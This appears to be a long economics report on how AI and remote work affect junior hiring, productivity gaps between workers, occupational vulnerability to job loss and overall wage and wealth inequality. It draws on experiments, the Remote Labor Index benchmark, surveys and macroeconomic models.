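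Experienced professionals look well protected in both accounts. Greater exposure to remote work was associated with higher starting pay for senior workers relative to junior ones. In the occupations whose AI exposure rose most, the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 grew by about 4.5% for each standard deviation of that increase, although unemployment among graduates who had worked in those occupations also rose by about half a percentage point.

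The remedies for the two causes also differ. If remote work caused the problem, Lambert and Schindler think firms could fix much of it by managing and training juniors better at a distance. They suggest that a loss caused by AI might need stronger measures, such as wage subsidies. Better supervision would do little for a young customer service worker whose employer had stopped hiring for the job.

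## Experiments with AI tools and with remote work

Two explanations for the decline in junior hiring are that remote work slows juniors' learning and that AI does the work juniors used to do. Experiments can test whether these effects occur by comparing people in the same job who do and don't have an AI tool, or who do and don't sit near their colleagues. They also measure how much each person produces, which payroll records do not.

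### Early trials of AI tools

The first large studies of generative AI found that it helped weaker workers most. In an experiment published in 2023, Noy and Zhang gave professional writing tasks to 453 graduates and let half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and the quality of their work rose by about 18%. The weaker writers improved most and, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, caught up with their stronger peers.

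Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found much the same in a real workplace the same year. They studied about 5,000 customer support agents at a company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. The gain was 34% for the newest and least skilled agents and close to zero for the best. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so beginners probably picked up the habits of good agents from it. The company phased the tool in instead of assigning it at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but the sample was large and the agents were doing their normal work.

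### Trials in which stronger users gain more

Newer studies agree that AI can narrow gaps, though not for every task or every kind of skill. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, compared people who had completed less than half a degree or never started one with people who had completed more than half. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With AI, both groups did better and the gap fell to 0.139.

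If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random member of the more educated group would outscore a random member of the less educated group about 65% of the time without AI and 54% of the time with it.

In their review of controlled trials, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that less-skilled people gain most from AI tools on well-defined tasks, while more-skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. This is probably because a chatbot can answer a clear question competently, which most helps people who couldn't have written the answer themselves. An open-ended task also requires someone to choose the question and notice when the answer is wrong. Senior analysts spend more of their time on open-ended tasks than junior analysts do.

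In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked participants, who stood in for early-career knowledge workers, to teach themselves a technical subject using either traditional resources or a language model. The language model raised performance on average, but the gains were very uneven. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who benefited, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were strong in these skills gained a great deal, while those who were weak in them gained little or did worse than they would have without AI.

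Giving participants maps of the main concepts made their results vary less, so an employer could probably reduce the gap by standardising how staff use AI. But the experiment was about studying, and people who learn badly with a chatbot might still do routine work well with one.

Anthropic's analysis of its coding tool, Claude Code, suggests that knowledge of the subject still helps people who program with AI. Sessions succeeded more often the more the user knew about the field, although intermediate users did nearly as well as experts. The analysis was observational, and experts may attempt harder projects, which would hide part of their advantage.

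The effects of AI also depend on how people use it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that when AI comments on a draft instead of writing it, less-skilled writers improve and experts do no worse. They also warn that most of these trials are artificial. A participant who spends an hour alone on a set task has no colleagues to ask and no client who changes the brief.

### Trials of home and hybrid working

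Trials of remote work give less reason to expect gaps to narrow. Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023), in *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, randomly assigned data entry workers in India to work at home or in an office. The sample was 300 to 350 people, according to IPA's project page, *Worker Selection, Productivity, and Firm Development in India*. Atkin and colleagues found that those at home were 18% less productive. Two-thirds of that difference was there on the first day, and the rest appeared because office workers learned faster.

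The workers who preferred to work from home were initially 12% faster and more accurate than those who preferred the office. But they were 27% less productive at home than in the office, compared with 13% for the others. Suppose that in the office, someone who prefers working there enters 100 records an hour and someone who prefers home enters 112. At home, the first would enter about 87 and the second about 82. Atkin and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to people with children or other care duties, who find it harder to take office jobs and harder to concentrate at home.

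In the best-known trial of hybrid work, Bloom, Han and Liang randomly divided 1,612 graduate employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com, who worked in fields such as engineering, marketing and finance, into two groups. For six months from August 2021, one half could work from home two days a week and the other half came in every day. The resignation rate was a third lower in the hybrid group, and the researchers found no difference in performance reviews or promotions over the following two years.

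These results are compatible. The Trip.com employees still spent three days a week in the office, where they could learn from one another, while the Indian workers were always at home and did a job that depended almost entirely on speed. Trip.com is the closer comparison for the analyst in the bank building.

*Working Remotely?* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2023) used the office closures of 2020 as a natural experiment at an American call centre. Going fully remote lowered call quality, mostly among inexperienced workers, and made promotion less likely. Even when everyone worked from home, people who had chosen remote jobs before the pandemic were about 8% less productive than those who had not.

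Remote work attracted weaker workers in the American firm and stronger ones in India, so a simple comparison of home and office staff would have understated the productivity of remote work in the first case and overstated it in the second. Emanuel and Harrington argue that this kind of sorting also held remote work back before 2020. All firms would have gained from offering it, but no single firm wanted to be the one that attracted the less productive applicants.

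### Engineers who sit near their colleagues

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais 2023, revised June 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how juniors learn. Its data come from software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer, where colleagues review and comment on every important code change. The records cover 1,055 engineers and 174,014 comments from August 2019 to December 2020.

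Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building and others were split between two buildings, ten minutes' walk apart. Often this depended only on whether there was a free desk near the team when someone joined. When the offices closed, the difference stopped mattering, which makes a difference-in-differences comparison possible:

| | Offices open | Offices closed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
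| Extra comments per program on teams in one building, compared with split teams | 1.92 | 0.57 | −1.35 |

A "program" here is one set of changes to the code. Following the same engineers over time gives a slightly larger drop of 1.47 comments, or 18.3%. Comments from people outside the team did not change in this way, so the teams in one building probably did not just have projects that needed more feedback.

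Teams whose members worked a ten-minute walk apart exchanged no more feedback than teams spread across the country. If even one member of a team was in another building, the members who still sat together gave each other 14.5% less feedback, probably because the whole team moved its daily meetings online.

Engineers who were young or new to the firm lost the most feedback. Compared with similar engineers whose teams were already split, young engineers lost 2.47 comments per program and new hires lost 2.03. There was no detectable effect among engineers who were neither young nor new. Women lost 3.71 comments and men lost 1.01. While the offices were open, young engineers on teams that sat together received more feedback than their older colleagues, but once everyone was at home, they received about the same amount.

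Feedback improved the engineers' code. After the firm asked staff to come in three days a week in 2023, engineers whose teammates were in the same city introduced bugs 1.4 percentage points less often than those with distant teammates. About 3.5% of programs at the firm had serious bugs. The reduction was about twice as large for new engineers. This comparison is less reliable than the one for 2020 because distant teams tended to have older engineers and different projects, though the gap appeared only once people were back in the office several days a week.

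Sitting with their team reduced senior engineers' own output. While the offices were open, those who sat with their team wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those on split teams. After the closures, their output rose by 0.58 programs a month relative to the others. This is a large change, since engineers typically wrote two programs a month in the main code base. One senior engineer called the findings "a punch in the gut" because she had felt more productive at home and suspected this was because she was mentoring less.

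Working apart therefore widens gaps among people in the same job and gives the firm less reason to hire beginners. More than half of the retailer's new engineers were under 29 before the offices closed and after they reopened, but fewer than a third were while everyone worked from home. The same economists estimate that remote work, by discouraging firms from hiring beginners, explains most of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment.

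The evidence comes from one firm with an unusually young workforce and a formal system for reviewing work. The feedback records end in 2020, before chatbots could review code. If beginners can now get useful comments from software, working away from colleagues may hurt them less than it did.

### AI agents on freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can do a whole job alone, whereas the AI trials above measure how much a tool helps a worker. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on online platforms, including 3D product designs, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files that came with it and the work the freelancer delivered. Half took more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

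An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, so a nearly finished project does not raise it.

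At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Many deliverables were incomplete, and some files would not open. The successes were mainly in audio editing, image making, report writing and simple data graphics. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Its two nearest rivals scored about 21%.

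Some of the increase up to July came from better test conditions. Agents had up to 24 hours, professional design software and a second AI agent to criticise each draft. Cost also matters, because automation harms workers most when it saves little money. The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 a project. If every attempt had cost that much, each accepted project would have cost about $950 including the failures, compared with an average freelancer's fee of $633. At a 41.3% success rate and the same limit, each accepted project would cost at most about $360.

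Human judgement is still the weak point of the evaluation. When the benchmark launched, evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would agree almost as often. Agreement will be harder to reach, and more informative, now that a large share of the work is good enough for evaluators to disagree about. Replacing the evaluators with AI does not help yet. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, when people had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture made by an image generator, and a judge would have to open the model to notice that the picture did not come from it.

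The index is directly relevant to occupations exposed to both AI and remote work because every project is received and delivered as files, like the work in most jobs that people can do from home. The clients were already buying work from people they had never met, so replacing a freelancer with software would change little about how they operate. A company that has learned to write briefs for remote contractors is in a similar position.

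High pay in itself may not protect this kind of work. The agents' success rate was no lower on projects that took people longer, and longer projects usually cost more. But the average fee of the freelancers in the index works out at about $22 an hour, a little below the American median wage, so the index provides little evidence about work paid at an analyst's rate.

The test also leaves out much of what office workers do, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to clients or working in a team. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in this and similar tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could replace a whole profession. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2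 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). A freelancer who sells finished drawings is therefore more at risk than an employee who produces similar drawings as part of a wider job.

### Why equal output need not mean equal pay

If AI narrows the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers, one might expect their pay to converge. A hypothetical bank has four analysts and needs 40 reports a week.

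| | Reports a week without AI | Reports a week with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two stronger analysts | 12 each | 15 each |
| Two weaker analysts | 8 each | 13 each |
| Total | 40 | 56 |

The gap in output falls from 50% to 15%. But three analysts can now write 43 reports, so the bank no longer needs a fourth and will probably let one of the weaker analysts go. The three who remain may earn what they did before. The person who gained most from AI would then have lost their job, and a study of analysts' pay would not include them.

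Pay can also fail to rise with output even without job losses. At the retailer, engineers on teams that sat together developed more skill than those on split teams, but the two groups earned about the same. Emanuel and colleagues think this is because the firm rewarded people for how they compared with their own teammates. The better-trained engineers gained by leaving, and by the end of the closures other firms had hired away almost a quarter of them, compared with a sixth of the engineers from split teams.

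When pay does respond, it may fall for the stronger workers without rising for the weaker ones. Autor and Thompson argue that a tool lowers a job's pay when it lets more people do the hard part. There are signs of this on the freelance platform Upwork. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly asking rates became more useful, and clients moved towards cheaper freelancers.

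That would narrow pay gaps by lowering pay at the top. But the change is modest and may have another cause. AI can write a polished profile for anyone, so clients may have stopped trusting profiles while still valuing skill as much as before. Some freelancers are also doing better. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI have larger budgets.

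Beginners gain most from AI in experiments, but juniors' starting pay falls most in Azar and colleagues' data. These findings are compatible because an employer whose beginners work faster may want fewer of them.

### Why trials cannot compare occupations

None of these trials shows how AI or remote work affects the pay gap between analysts and cleaners, because each compares people who do the same work, some of whom were given a tool or a different place to work. Technology changes pay across the economy through pay scales, the number of jobs and product prices, and an experiment with a few hundred people is too small to affect these.

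Comparing the results of separate trials, such as a 34% gain for new support agents and a 40% saving of time for writers, doesn't show which occupation will earn more. That depends on how much more support or writing customers will buy and how many other people can now do the work.

The education experiment comes closest to testing how AI affects pay gaps between occupations, because people with and without degrees usually have different jobs. But its participants all did the same tasks, and an employer might still require a degree. A trial that could answer the question would have to introduce AI to whole occupations in some cities and not in others, then track the pay of all workers, including cleaners, for years.

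## Surveys of who uses AI and who could absorb a job loss

Experiments measure how much more a worker produces with AI, but they do not follow people who lose their jobs to it. What happens to them depends on more than exposure. Financial analysts and general office clerks both score 0.50 on Eloundou and colleagues' index of AI exposure, but an analyst who lost a job would usually have more savings and more employers within reach.

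Adaptive capacity is a worker's ability to move to new work after losing a job, without a large or lasting loss of income. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored the adaptive capacity of workers in 356 American occupations, which employ 95.9% of the workforce.

### How the adaptive capacity score works

The score has four components:

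- savings, meaning the typical household's wealth apart from its home, business and vehicles, minus unsecured debts
- transferable skills, meaning how closely the O*NET skills of the occupation match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones
- nearby jobs, meaning how densely employment is packed into the areas where people in the occupation work
- age, meaning the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score

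Manning and Aguirre chose these because earlier research links each of them to the cost of losing a job. For example, Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs were 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44. They express each component in standard deviations from the average and combine them with equal weights:

average = (savings + skills + nearby jobs − share aged 55 or older) ÷ 4

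An occupation with average skills that is one standard deviation above average on savings, nearby jobs and the share of older workers would get (1 + 0 + 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.25, since the share of older workers is subtracted. The last step ranks the averages, so a score of 75 means that the typical worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75% of American workers.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
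|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 0.60 | 100 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 0.58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 0.62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 0.50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.59 | 14 | 1.7 million |

The last row leaves out legal, medical and executive secretaries.

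Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity and 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity. If the two measures were unrelated, those figures would be about 18.6 million and 9.3 million.

All 6.1 million are in ten occupations, and more than four-fifths are general office clerks or in the two groups of secretaries in the table. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that women hold 86% of these jobs. Most are the clerical jobs that are exposed to AI but not to remote work.

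Pay is not part of the score, but it probably has a large effect on it through savings. Of the score's four components, savings have the strongest correlation with exposure (0.59). Well-paid professionals are more exposed to AI, but they can also better afford a period without work.

### Testing the weights and assumptions

The components are weighted equally for simplicity. Manning and Aguirre publish the correlations between them, which are enough to calculate the effect of other weights. With equal weights, the calculation gives 0.50, matching their figure.

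| Weights | Correlation between AI exposure and capacity |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 |
| Savings count double | 0.57 |
| Age counts double | 0.36 |
| Nearby jobs left out | 0.38 |
| Savings left out | 0.30 |

Exposed workers have more capacity on average under every set of weights, but much of the relationship comes from their savings.

The number of vulnerable workers is far less stable. Office clerks and medical secretaries are just inside the bottom quarter, and receptionists are just outside it. Drawing the line at the bottom 20% of workers instead of 25% would cut the count from 6.1 million to about 2.3 million, and drawing it at 30% would raise the count to about 7.4 million. In the book-chapter version of the study, which covers 300 occupations and 91.9% of the workforce, Manning and Aguirre count only 3.3 million vulnerable workers. That count is nearly half lower, although the coverage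 differs only modestly.

*An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) rebuilt the score for 388 occupations, using public data in place of a commercial source on where people work, and found a correlation of 0.47. The replication checks the arithmetic and the data, but it cannot test the assumptions because it makes the same ones.

The economist Dimitris Papanikolaou (2025) questioned several of those assumptions in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, which comments on an earlier draft. He pointed out that leaving out housing ignores many households' main form of saving, and he argued that the weights should come from evidence on how much each characteristic helps people who lose their jobs.

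His point about age matters most here. Young people may switch occupations more easily, but most of their lifetime earnings are still ahead of them, so a bad start can cost them more. The score counts a young workforce as an advantage, although beginners in exposed occupations have fared worst since 2022. Established analysts' savings do not help a graduate who cannot get a first job as an analyst.

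The measure of transferable skills is higher for workers whose skills suit other large and growing occupations, but it does not account for whether AI could also do that work. An analyst's skills might transfer easily to accounting or management consulting, which are also highly exposed. Manning and colleagues accept that the score works best when job losses are isolated and related occupations remain stable.

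Analysts can apply for remote jobs far from home, whereas receptionists mostly depend on nearby employers. A score that counts only the density of local jobs may therefore understate the difference in how well the two groups could absorb a job loss.

Records of what happened to displaced workers are a better test of who could absorb a job loss than any constructed score. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* estimates that training raised the earnings of displaced workers from AI-exposed jobs by about $1,470 a quarter, but workers from less exposed jobs gained more. Exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. These gains came mainly from recent years when employers were short of staff. The sample had relatively low incomes, so the results probably apply more to clerks than to analysts, and they suggest that clerks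 can recover if employers are hiring.

Evidence from earlier technology also suggests that well-paid workers may not always cope. Papanikolaou and three colleagues studied American workers' earnings between 1980 and 2010 and found that even where new technology raised demand for an occupation, the people already in it lost a little on average while new entrants gained. The losses were largest among older workers and those who earned more than others in the same job, possibly because their skills were specific to the old way of working.

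### Who uses AI at work

Workers might also protect themselves by learning to use AI before their jobs change. In surveys by Bick and colleagues, cited in Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), the share of American workers who use generative AI in their jobs rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026. Henseke's own study covers about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them surveyed in the first half of 2024. Interviewers questioned them face to face, which avoids the bias of online panels. On average, 12% used generative AI for work, but the share ranged from under 3% in some countries to about a quarter in others.

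Henseke found that people in more exposed occupations were more likely to use AI, and that the increase was steeper for graduates, people whose work involves analysis and problem-solving, and people with a say in workplace decisions. Workplace size made no clear difference. A clerk and an analyst with the same exposure score may therefore have quite different chances of using AI.

AI use also rises with income. Revelio Labs reports that workers who use AI earn about twice as much as those who do not, mostly because they are in better-paid occupations. Among workers with the same occupation and exposure, AI users earn 10% more.

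The gap in use does not seem to be closing yet. In 2024 nearly half of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs used generative AI, compared with one in eight in personal services. In Bick and colleagues' surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, about 80% of personal financial advisers used it, compared with only 14% of janitors. The occupations differ between the two periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the growth has been in office work. In Britain, too, use rose between late 2023 and mid-2024 among the most exposed workers but not among the least exposed.

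The gap in the share of people who use AI must eventually stop growing, because the share among financial advisers can rise by only another 20 percentage points, but the gap in how much people use AI could continue to widen.

Women use AI less than men, even in similar work. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that women in exposed occupations were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for their jobs, and the gap remained between colleagues who did the same tasks. Women more often said they needed training, while men who did not use AI more often blamed employer restrictions. Across Europe, Henseke found the gender gap mainly in the most exposed occupations.

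### Gains and risks for people who use it

Revelio Labs calculates that women could lose 2% of pay because they use AI less than men. It multiplies its 10% pay premium for AI users by the 20-point gap in use. This assumes that using AI raises pay, but employers may equally give AI tools to their better-paid staff, or ambitious people may try them first. Much of the 10% premium probably has causes other than AI use, because the Danish records showed no average effect of AI use on pay by the end of 2024.

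Using AI could still help people keep a job or move to a better one, but it may also show them how replaceable they are. Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026) quotes the economist Jon Hartley, who reports with three colleagues that AI use is widespread but has not yet greatly disrupted the labour market as a whole. But workers see a substantial risk of losing their jobs, especially if they have used AI and found it can do key parts of their work.

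These workers know their own tasks better than the people who rate O*NET descriptions, so their fears have some value as evidence. But a worker who can judge whether AI drafts a good letter may still be wrong about whether the employer will cut staff, which also depends on customers, costs and competitors. Surveys of people in work also miss those who are out of work because of AI. Answers about AI use depend on what people recognise as AI, and many office programs now include it without prominent labels.

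Henseke also tested whether AI use had begun to change the tasks people do and found no clear effect. His data are from 2024, when few Europeans used AI, so the result is weak evidence about AI's effect today.

### Women in exposed jobs

Women are more exposed to AI than men in most of the 138 countries that *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares. The main exceptions are countries where many women work in farming. According to the news site 7news, a brief covering 436 occupations worldwide found that 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones.

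Men and women also tend to do different kinds of work. Male-dominated occupations include construction and manufacturing, where exposure is low, and computing and engineering, where both exposure and pay are high, so exposure should rise fairly closely with pay among them. Female-dominated occupations include clerical work, which is highly exposed and modestly paid, and nursing, which pays more but is less exposed, so exposure is more evenly spread across pay levels.

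An OECD analysis found that men and women were about equally exposed overall. Women held few of the jobs in the most exposed occupations, such as science and engineering professionals and chief executives, but women, particularly those without degrees, were over-represented in clerical jobs. The comparison between men and women therefore depends on how an index ranks engineers against clerks.

Clerical jobs are also one reason exposure doesn't rise steadily with pay across the whole workforce. On one measure in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, 23.9% of workers in the second-lowest-paid fifth are in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 21.9% in the middle fifth. On another measure, the shares are 33.7% and 25.2%. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that White and especially Asian Americans tend to work in more exposed occupations than other groups.

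In *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues (2025) studied women in six economies. In jobs that AI is more likely to replace, the lowest-paid women more often left the workforce. This supports the idea that low-paid clerical workers are less able to adapt, though the women may have left for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Caste and exposure among Indian graduates

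Low exposure can also be a sign of exclusion from good jobs. In *The Privilege of Exposure*, Mishra (2026) matched three exposure indexes to India's 2025 labour force survey, which included about 83,000 working graduates. Mishra compared upper-caste graduates with those from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for groups that have faced the most severe historical disadvantage. After adjusting for district, age and sex, Scheduled Caste graduates were about 0.25 standard deviations less exposed to AI than upper-caste graduates, and Scheduled Tribe graduates about 0.33 less.

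Part of the gap arises because many graduates from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes do work that needs no degree. About 32% of Scheduled Tribe graduates and 25% of Scheduled Caste graduates work on farms or in elementary jobs such as construction labour, compared with 12% of upper-caste graduates. But a gap remains within office work. Software developers make up 5.3% of upper-caste graduates and 2.1% of Scheduled Caste graduates.

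The gap between upper-caste and Scheduled Caste graduates is wider among those aged 15 to 30 than among those over 45, so older discrimination alone does not explain it. The gap is about half as large in the public sector, where the government reserves jobs for disadvantaged groups.

Exposed jobs pay more, up to a point. On the index of Felten, Raj and Seamans, one standard deviation more exposure goes with about 22% higher pay among salaried graduates. On the International Labour Organization's index, which puts the most automatable clerical jobs at the top, the relationship is a curve:

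difference in log pay = 0.189 × exposure − 0.090 × exposure²

Pay is highest in occupations with exposure about one standard deviation above average (0.189 ÷ (2 × 0.090) = 1.05), where it is 10% higher than at average exposure. At two standard deviations above average, pay is only about 2% higher than at average exposure.

Mishra expects AI to widen the caste gap in earnings because upper-caste graduates hold the jobs in which AI should make people more productive. The pay premium in these jobs is not enough to show this, because few Indians outside IT and finance use AI yet, so the premium mostly reflects what the jobs already paid. If AI held down pay in exposed jobs, as Azar and colleagues found in the United States, the caste gap could narrow even if no graduate from a disadvantaged caste were better off.

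## Estimates of the effect on overall inequality

A national pay gap, such as India's caste gap, can narrow even if no low-paid worker becomes better off. The effect of AI and remote work on overall inequality depends on which occupations gain or lose, how many people work in them and where they are on the pay scale.

### Four groups of workers and one measure of inequality

Imagine an economy with 100 workers. The numbers are invented but loosely follow American patterns.

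| Exposed to | Examples | Workers | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both AI and remote work | Analysts, software developers | 30 | $90,000 |
| Remote work only | Lawyers, therapists | 10 | $80,000 |
| AI only | Tellers, receptionists | 20 | $45,000 |
| Neither | Cleaners, construction labourers | 40 | $40,000 |

The top group earns 2.25 times as much as the bottom group, which is also the economy's 90/10 ratio. The Gini coefficient takes everyone's pay into account. It is 0 if all workers earn the same and close to 1 if one worker earns everything, and the formula is

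Gini = average pay gap between two workers picked at random ÷ (2 × average pay)

In this example, the average pay gap between two randomly chosen workers is $23,400, counting the cases where the same worker is chosen twice, and average pay is $60,000. The Gini is the average gap divided by twice average pay, or 23,400 ÷ 120,000 = 0.195. Real countries have higher Ginis because pay also varies within groups.

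| Case | Average pay | Top-to-bottom ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60,000 | 2.25 | 0.195 |
| Pay falls 10% in jobs exposed to both | $57,300 | 2.03 | 0.171 |
| Pay falls 10% in clerical jobs (AI only) | $59,100 | 2.25 | 0.198 |
| Workers exposed to both become more productive and earn 10% more | $62,700 | 2.48 | 0.217 |

A pay cut for well-paid exposed workers reduces inequality on both measures, and a pay rise increases it. A cut in clerical pay does not change the ratio, because clerks are at neither end of the pay scale. It barely changes the Gini, because clerks fall further behind professionals but also lose most of their lead over cleaners.

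Inequality would rise more if clerks lost their jobs instead of taking pay cuts. If employers dismissed two of the 20 clerks and kept the rest on full pay, the Gini among people in work would still be 0.195. Counting the two dismissed clerks as earning nothing raises it to 0.212, an increase that a study based on payroll records would miss.

Pay losses among juniors also have little effect on overall inequality. Suppose the 30 workers exposed to both shocks are 20 seniors on $105,000 and 10 juniors on $60,000. Splitting the group this way raises the starting Gini to 0.217. If juniors' pay then falls by 10%, the Gini drops slightly, to 0.216, because juniors in these jobs still earn more than clerks and cleaners. But seniors then earn 94% more than juniors in the same occupation, up from 75%. The fall in juniors' starting pay that Azar and colleagues found could therefore be serious for those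 workers and have almost no effect on national inequality.

Remote work can reduce measured inequality without making anyone worse off. If all 40 workers who can do their jobs from home accepted 8% less pay to do so, the average discount that Mas and Pallais estimated, the Gini would fall from 0.195 to 0.175, almost as much as it would after a 10% pay cut for the exposed professionals.

### Technology and American pay since 1980

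Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022) estimates how much earlier automation changed American pay. They divided workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and measured how far each group had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. The relative fall in pay for groups specialised in this work accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over about four decades. The estimate covers pay gaps between groups, such as older men without degrees and younger women with them, but not gaps within a group.

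Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, explains much of the same history as a contest between the demand for graduates, which technology raises, and the supply of them, which depends on schools and colleges. In its simplest form,

growth in graduates' pay premium = (growth in relative demand for graduates − growth in their relative supply) ÷ σ

Here σ measures how easily employers can substitute graduates for other workers. Suppose it is 1.5 and relative demand for graduates grows by 3% a year. If supply also grows by 3%, the premium does not change. If supply growth slows to 1.5%, the premium rises by 1% a year, even though technology is advancing no faster.

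Average schooling rose by almost 0.8 years per decade among Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but by 0.27 years per decade among those born between 1951 and 1993. Katz calculates that rising returns to education explain 75% of the increase in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but 33% of the increase from 2000 to 2023.

Katz's explanation overlaps with Acemoglu and Restrepo's, because automating routine work is one way technology raises the relative demand for graduates, so their percentages should not be added together.

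Katz's simple model has become less accurate, predicting a higher graduate premium in the 2020s than the actual one, which has been flat since 2015. He thinks the model needs to allow for remote work, how jobs bundle tasks, and AI's potential to automate non-routine tasks. Generative AI can do more of graduates' work than earlier computers could, so it could lower the premium instead of raising it.

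### AI with modest effects

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He calculates this by multiplying the share of work that AI takes over or speeds up by the average cost saving. He expects AI to increase inequality less than earlier automation did, because it affects demographic groups more evenly. But he finds no evidence that it will reduce inequality in pay, and he expects the gap between income from capital and income from work to widen.

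In his forecast, high exposure among professionals does not narrow pay gaps, partly because he compares demographic groups. Women without degrees, for example, often do clerical work that is highly exposed to AI, so losses in well-paid jobs and in clerical jobs can largely offset each other's effect on pay gaps.

The size of the effect he forecasts is less certain than its direction. The forecast relies on exposure scores from 2023 and on early experiments, and AI systems can now complete tasks that raters at the time thought impossible. A larger share of affected tasks would raise the productivity gain and make any difference in exposure between groups matter more.

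### AI that replaces well-paid work

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) modelled AI's effect on pay and wealth in the United Kingdom. They used a household survey with 28,588 workers and defined exposed occupations as the highest-scoring ones that together make up 30% of hours worked. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in exposed occupations, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. The highest-income tenth of workers also had the most wealth and kept more of it in risky assets with high returns, such as company shares.

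In their model, pay in each occupational group is proportional to

(1 − share of the group's tasks done by capital) × the group's weight in the economy × total output

Suppose that AI raises the share of analysts' tasks done by capital, which includes software and machines, from 40% to 48% and does not change cleaners' tasks, while output rises by 10.6%, as in the main AI forecast. Analysts' pay then falls by 4% ((0.52 ÷ 0.60) × 1.106 = 0.96), and cleaners' pay rises by 10.6%.

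If AI complements analysts by making their remaining work more valuable, their weight might rise by 5%, which would turn their 4% fall into a gain of nearly 1%. But the weights must add up to the same total, so other groups' weights would have to fall. If cleaners' weight fell by 5%, their gain would shrink from 10.6% to 5%.

The table compares the forecasts with the model's results for automation from 1980 to 2014. The Gini changes are in percentage points, so a rise of 2 points would take a Gini from 0.30 to 0.32.

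| Outcome | Earlier automation | AI replaces work | AI also complements some workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 |
| Wealth Gini | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% |
| Average pay | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% |

In the AI forecasts, pay inequality falls and wealth inequality rises because AI lowers professionals' pay but raises the returns on the assets they own. For the best-paid workers, the extra capital income is larger than the lost pay. When Rockall and colleagues also assumed that AI raised productivity across the economy, average pay rose by 1.6% and output by 12.2%, but the Gini results for pay and wealth stayed the same.

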